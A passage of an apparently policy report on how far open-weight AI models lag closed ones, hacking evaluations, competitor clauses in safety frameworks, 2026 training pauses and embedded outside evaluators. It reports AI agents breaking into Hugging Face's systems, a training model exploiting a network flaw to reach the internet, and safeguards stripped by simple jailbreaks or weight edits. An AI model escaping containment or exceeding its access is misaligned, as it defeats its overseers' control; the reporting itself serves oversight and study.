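Public tests may instead understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones do so by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since people with private tests often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may not run them well.

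### Why a lag on one kind of task does not carry over to another

According to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking abilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, so it was six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, one of them for an unusual test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

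| Estimate | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General abilities of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
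| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

Developers choose what to train for, so a model can be nearly level with the frontier in one area and far behind in another. UK AISI warns against generalising from its hacking tests to other capabilities. Many company safety frameworks also cover biological and chemical weapons, and none of the estimates above shows how soon an open-weight model could help somebody make such weapons.

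### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, which left outside testers up to eleven days to examine it before anyone could download it. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places it just behind the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many general benchmarks.

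Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline for releasing the model's weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

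Kimi K3 did better in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, where it reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack a small, poorly defended network if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. However, the simulated network has no defenders and no alarms that would penalise a clumsy intruder.

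These results are preliminary, and Kimi K3's aggregate score rests on ExploitBench alone. The comparison also exaggerates the gap that matters to a would-be attacker. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks without any such change. On the other hand, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many users will have to rent it from a hosting company, which can refuse them service.

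### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Zhipu's own scores put the model slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at identifying flaws from source code (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78%). Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified these figures.

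CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April, and found that both could build complete attacks without human help. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports results from two benchmarks. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

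Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also edited GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals, and the model kept most of its normal abilities.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits commercially from a finding that an open-weight rival is dangerous. But Zhipu had delayed releasing the weights because of the same abilities, and a government body had separately ranked the model first among open-weight systems. More importantly, Mythos Preview was no longer the frontier. Epoch estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on hacking as a whole. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. On building exploits alone, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind Mythos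 Preview.

The lag determines how long defenders have to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A government that negotiates early access gets the same kind of head start. After finding a flaw, defenders also need time to get the fix to users. Epoch's researchers showed in October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped and turn them into working attacks. They did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

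### Prices and the House report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committ“chairmen”, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote the report and say they want to reduce American reliance on Chinese AI. In their foreword they compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They announced the findings in a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and in its full headline accused China of trying to get American companies addicted. Some of the evidence came from classified briefings and closed meetings, so outsiders cannot check it.

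The chairmen nevertheless accept that companies have good commercial reasons for choosing these models, citing cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. They find that no American open-weight model competes at the price customers want. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the small unit of text that providers charge for).

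The price ratio between US and Chinese models depends heavily on which models one compares. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25, about 89 times as much. But a cheap model may use more tokens to do the same work. UK AISI instead compared the cost per completed hacking task, using only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2, the most capable Chinese model in the comparison, cost $6.12, a ratio of 2.5. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45.

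### What the OpenRouter figures cover

The best-known evidence of adoption comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. The chairmen report that in August 2026 open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens requested from the United States. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a separate figure, that Chinese models alone handled about 60% of American companies' tokens in July. One estimate for the first week of July was 63%, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

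OpenRouter's data omits models that companies run on their own machines, so the chairmen warn that it could drastically understate the use of Chinese models. Casper and colleagues describe the same difficulty with open-weight models generally. The data also overstates Chinese models' share in other ways, which the chairmen have less reason to stress. It omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a switching service are probably more inclined than most to shop around on price.

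A share of tokens is also very different from a share of revenue. If open-weight models handled 60% of tokens at a thirtieth of the closed models' price, they would earn about 5% of the money spent. At a tenth of the price, they would earn about 13%. Real prices vary by model, but these illustrative figures show how closed developers could lose most of the traffic on such a service and keep most of the income.

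Other adoption figures have turned out to be lower than they first seemed. In late 2025, many people understood Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to have said that 80% of American AI start-ups used Chinese models. He later explained that he meant 80% of those using open-weight models, or 16% to 24% of the total, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

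### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

Airbnb, one of three companies the committees looked at closely, used Alibaba's Qwen to build a customer service agent. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised the model as fast and cheap, and the company told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". But Airbnb told CNBC that its use of Chinese models was "limited" and that certified American providers ran all of them. Running the models this way keeps customers' data away from the Chinese developer but doesn't remove any fault already in the weights.

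DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks model files cryptographically for tampering. The chairmen argue that ordinary tests may miss security problems in Chinese models. Uren calls this part of their case "a bit handwavy", because hidden faults are possible in any AI system and the companies already seemed to be taking precautions.

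Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after the launch (Jones 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). It has since told the House committees investigating it that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* notes that SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops the competing Grok models. Congressional pressure may have changed Anysphere's plans, but SpaceX already had a reason to replace Kimi.

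All three companies told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Customers who switch for those reasons would have left whether or not the closed developer had made safety promises. The growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence that developers lose much business by making such promises.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Leakage, in which activity moves from developers bound by a rule to those who are not, should be easier to see when a closed model suddenly becomes unavailable. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 looks like such a case. If the suspension pushed many customers towards open-weight models, those models' share should have risen above its existing trend in June and July.

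The available figures show no such rise. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter in February, according to Sinolytics. PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic*, a second-hand account of CNBC's reporting, puts their share above 60% in May, before the suspension. In July it was about 60%. The May figure covers all developers and the July figure covers only American companies, so comparing them could miss a modest shift and would miss one that lasted only days.

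Even a clear jump would have had more than one possible explanation. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself, at roughly half the running cost. In July, Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, attributed the previous quarter's surge in open-weight use to the price of flagship models (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). Fable 5's customers could also have switched to another closed model. Settling the question would require weekly records of what those customers used before, during and after the suspension.

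The US government restricted exports of Mythos under a directive it later revoked. In June, while the restrictions were in force, Cyber Security News observed that anyone in the world could download GLM-5.2. But restrictions cause leakage only when customers have a good enough substitute. GLM-5.2 was only roughly at the level of Opus 4.6 on hacking, so a customer who had lost Mythos could not have replaced it with a download.

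### Disputed causes of catch-up

The chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. They say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. This would establish that copying took place, but it is harder to determine how much ability came from it. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond when Axios asked for comment. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also did not immediately answer Jones's questions in April, when the committees' inquiry began.

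Zhipu says GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to the launch announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when its developer trains it further for particular kinds of work. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen add that Zhipu credited reinforcement learning in longer and more varied settings. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out the use of another model's outputs, because a developer can also use those in post-training.

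The hacking results offer a rough test of the distillation theory. Closed models tend to refuse dangerous requests, so a model trained largely on their answers should do well at ordinary work but badly at building exploits. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for its weak results. GLM-5.3 fits much less well, because it matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic had let only selected partners use Mythos Preview, so Zhipu could hardly have collected its answers in bulk through ordinary customer accounts, though it might have learned from other American systems.

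Independent research by Chinese laboratories has also helped narrow the gap. *Two Loops*, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress and is critical of Beijing, credits them with advances in model design and training that have become industry standards. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* emphasises their work on models that need less computing power. SemiAnalysis reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 makes about 2.5 times better use of additional computing than its predecessor.

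Such efficiency matters more when chips are scarce, though American officials think Chinese developers have partly avoided the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The chairmen also point to state investment funds and subsidised computing, which let developers sell at a loss. Government support may explain the low prices better than it explains the short lag, since money alone does not produce a better training method.

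These causes can operate together, but what closed developers can do about the lag depends on which matters most. If it is distillation, a developer can slow its followers by limiting access to its best models and detecting fraudulent accounts. If it is the followers' own research, restricting a model gives defenders time but does little to delay the next open-weight release. The supply of cheap models could also shrink for reasons unrelated to ability. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese developers' technology, including open-weight models.

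### Evidence of harm

Most of the evidence that open-weight models help attackers comes from laboratories. The strongest case outside the laboratory is in South Korea, where attackers broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days of one another in late September and early October 2026. The House chairmen, citing public reports, say the attacker used a DeepSeek model to run an open-source tool made in China for testing network defences.

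If that account is right, an open-weight developer's model was used in a serious crime, but it is harder to say what difference the model made. UK AISI had found DeepSeek's V4-Pro well behind the frontier at attacking simulated networks, so the breaches may have resulted more from weak defences or a skilled attacker than from any new capability. It also matters whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used a hosted service, because a host could have noticed the attack and closed the account.

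Open-weight models help defenders too. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to defend itself when agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into its systems in July.

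## Promises that loosen when a competitor does not match them

Some AI companies' safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which let a developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not match it. The companies wrote these clauses before open-weight models came within a few months of their own models' capabilities. A company losing sales to a new competitor can use the clause to cut its compliance costs without leaving the governance arrangement altogether. One careless developer could therefore lead all the others to lower their standards.

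### How OpenAI's clause works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a competitor clause since April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

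The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then lower its own requirements, but only if it meets these conditions:

1. It must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done.
2. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
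4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI could weaken its safeguards only in the area where the rival was careless, so a rival's badly protected hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. In the affected area, OpenAI could relax the security that protects the weights from theft or its defences against users seeking dangerous help. The clause has no expiry date and no rule for restoring a safeguard later.

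OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Senior management then decides, under the oversight of a board committee. No government or outside evaluator has to agree that the rival was careless. The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025).

A competitor can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI is not separately required to announce that a rival changed the result of this ordinary review, so outsiders would have to work it out from whatever reasoning OpenAI published about the release.

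In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other developers did too. Meta, in its own 2025 framework, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor released an equivalent model, Meta's would no longer be unique, so its risk rating could fall without Meta formally relaxing anything.

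OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are less exposed to this problem because they use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon with the help available from 2021 tools. The baseline for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model released in 2026 therefore cannot make a later model count as less dangerous, although it may still change how a company responds to the danger.

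### Whether an open-weight release could trigger it

OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between open-weight and closed rivals. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is probably the best candidate so far for triggering it, because it has weak safeguards and can build complete attacks by itself. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking is to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI could more easily check whether GLM-5.3 can do this than whether a closed model can, because it can run GLM-5.3's weights itself.

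The fourth condition, that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, would mean very little if users can remove the rival's safeguards, because almost any protection on a hosted service is stronger than that. OpenAI included this condition to prevent a race to the bottom, but it works only if the rival has meaningful safeguards.

That leaves the second condition, the effect on overall risk, as the main limit. If OpenAI relaxed the safeguards on an old model no better than GLM-5.3, attackers might gain little that they could not already download. Relaxing them on its newest model would give attackers abilities that no open-weight model yet has. The High category covers both cases, so the protection depends on OpenAI distinguishing between them honestly and measuring well how far open-weight models lag behind its own.

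An open-weight release is also a permanent trigger. Zhipu, for example, cannot add safeguards to copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. If a careless closed developer later strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI would lose its reason for having weaker ones.

As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have formally invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, and the company does not appear to have made one. It instead called for stronger safeguards on 1 September, less than three weeks after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical for hacking, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating.

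The clause itself may change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by December. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had published a companion document on complying with Californian and European rules, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

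### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

The current version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes maintaining or improving its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" it alone.

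An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects Anthropic's obligations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. The last column shows what would probably happen if an open-weight developer reached the same level.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Effect of an open-weight rival at the same level |
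|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead | The lead disappears, and the promise ends |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary | One developer without a strong argument is enough to end the promise |
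| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | None |

An open-weight developer would have particular trouble making the safety argument in the second row. At this level, Anthropic's recommendations call for a strong case that neither misuse nor theft of the weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, and the developer cannot prevent misuse of the copies.

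A secretive new developer would leave OpenAI's obligations unchanged but could release Anthropic from some of its own. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival was careless, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals.

The first two rows leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but it does not promise one. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models already create the danger, it must publish how its rivals compare, how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If that reason plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve.

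This procedure is Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's clause. It requires more explanation and higher-level approval than that clause, but it does not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the careless rival. Anthropic's own plans set a separate minimum, although the board can change those too after consulting the trust and publishing the new text.

On the security of model weights, new competitors make Anthropic's recommendations stricter. The level of security it recommends depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. If a capable new developer or its government refused to join such a regime, the companies inside would need better protection against theft.

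### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that pauses alone may not reduce it. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models and to influence others. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

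That admission weakens the case for dropping the promise in February. Anthropic could have kept the promise and added a narrow exception for documented cases where a careless rival was about to overtake it. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead promises to delay only if it can establish particular facts about its competitors.

Any company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps developing AI. Some of these companies may be right, but the reasoning doesn't show which ones, and if they all make this argument to a government, none of them will pause.

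Anthropic had a second reason for loosening its policy that has little to do with competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that this gave the company a reason not to make the declaration. The new policy requires regular risk reports that describe the danger even when Anthropic decides to proceed. If this makes the company more candid, the public gets better information but a weaker promise. This argument is stronger than the one about competitors, but it still relies on Anthropic to judge its own models.

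Supporters of the change point out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. Critics reply that the old text read as an unconditional promise to stop, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one if it meant that. The critics have the stronger argument here. Warning that a promise may change is different from making a promise that binds only under certain conditions, because a company that gives the warning must at least change the promise openly. Anthropic did so, announcing the revision and explaining its reasons (Anthropic, 2026).

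Anthropic also rewrote its pledge openly, whereas the theory of gradual institutional change would have predicted drift. It is unclear whether new competitors caused this, since the company feared a situation that it said had not occurred.

### The 2026 training pauses

The companies did slow down in 2026, but after failures of their own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and OpenAI then paused some frontier work that involved running code or using the internet. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Free Press Journal and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* report that by 18 August OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. That run restarted on 28 August.

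Another interruption followed in September, after a model in training used a flaw in the network settings on the 20th to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

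Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Neither company waited for its competitors to agree before pausing. This counts against the strongest version of the collective action argument, that a company facing close rivals cannot risk stopping. But the pauses were short: OpenAI's two, of two weeks and 11 days, total about a fifth of the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for the best open-weight models, and the first covered only part of its training. A company can stop for that long without an open-weight rival catching up, although a closed rival may be much closer behind.

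OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it would accept a commercial cost. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited the model as one the company had held back to meet its safety standards. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's new requirements slow releases, but it does not make those requirements conditional on what other developers do.

### The pledge to admit outside evaluators

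Competition can also tighten promises when a company feels pressure to match a rival's stronger one. In July 2026, employees wrote a letter about the pace of AI development, and researchers later left Anthropic and warned about existential threats. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. He wanted companies and governments to coordinate, but the step Anthropic committed to on its own was letting independent evaluators work inside the company.

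Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump's voluntary accord encouraged companies to use outside auditors or evaluators. A small group of mostly nonprofit evaluators suddenly became central to the industry's plans, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC report.

The case for having evaluators inside the company is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the July Hugging Face break-in happened well before any public release, so a final check could not have caught it. Evaluators also need to see whether the company monitors all of its models and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from such work, but its description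 of the break-in is hard to dispute.

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on 15 October, when it announced that it was giving METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

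Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic says it is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against using evaluators that have other significant business with the companies they assess.

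OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

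Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Each evaluator gets the material it needs for a particular assessment. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz like contract work.

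OpenAI presented these pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord commits companies to less than the pledge did, so they can satisfy it without giving anyone employee-level access. Altman's pledge brought outsiders into OpenAI within about two months, which is more than a competitor clause has achieved. However, he matched Anthropic's promise before either company had settled the terms of their promises.

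Outside evaluators also disrupt a company's work much less than a pause does. CNA describes them as a safeguard that companies promote because it need not slow development. A rival can therefore match this promise without delaying a launch, so the episode is weak evidence that companies would match one another's delays.

The evaluators' reports could still make future promises easier to keep. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors applies only if there is strong evidence about their safety measures. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and published assessments of OpenAI could provide some of that evidence. Anthropic would need similar evidence about every other developer with a highly capable model, including any that publishes its weights.

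## What happens to a pledge when new companies sign or refuse

When new companies sign an existing pledge, a form of layering, its text usually changes little. The existing signatories benefit most if the newcomers accept the same tests and delays. Whether newcomers do so is partly documented, at least for the oldest of these pledges.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not these commitments.

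The White House widened the scope of the commitments when the second group joined. The July text covered only models more powerful than any that had yet been released by any company. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This is stricter for a company behind the frontier, which could have signed the July text and kept releasing models that none of the commitments covered. Both versions exempt a model that is weaker than its developer's best, even if it is the strongest model anyone can download.

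Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had kept that part of the pledge. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

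The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The table below shows the average published scores by date of signature, with Apple included only in the column for all sixteen.

| Commitment | All 16 | July 2023 group (7) | September 2023 group (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find faults) | 35% | 57% | 21% |
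| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 69% | 45% |

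Half of the companies got a full score for marking content because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84%. On weight security, the September group's 13% comes entirely from Palantir, which has a full score in the study's table but zero in its text. If zero is correct, the average for all sixteen companies falls to 17%, the figure in the study's abstract.

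The most valuable thing a government gets from the pledge is probably information about risks that companies do not give the public. On the public evidence, only OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed in July 2023, gave the government such information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The nine companies that signed later more than doubled the pledge's membership, but there is no public evidence that they shared any.

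These scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. Except in the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish what they did, and they may have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues were sometimes generous. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with the child-safety organisation Thorn, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter about bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

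### Why the later signatories scored lower

Having less time doesn't explain the September group's scores. Those companies had over 15 months before the scoring ended, only about two months less than the first seven. Apple had about five months, so time may account for part of its score.

Size does not explain the gap either. Nvidia scored 50%, IBM 53% and Apple 13%, and all three are far larger than Anthropic.

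The remaining explanation is the kind of work the companies do. Six of the first seven signatories build general-purpose models at or near the frontier and are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. They averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored 37%, no higher than Adobe or Stability AI. Its score is not a clean test of whether signing early matters, because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

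Many of the later signatories mainly supply chips or data, or build software on top of other companies' models. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking such different businesses to make essentially the same promises, including asking companies that largely do not develop models to promise to secure model weights. They prefer the approach of a separate set of 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

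A low score therefore matters more for some newcomers than for others. A company that trains no powerful models does the public very little harm by not testing whether models can help with weapons. Cohere and Stability AI do train models, so their low scores are harder to excuse.

### Seoul, and the Chinese companies' own pledge

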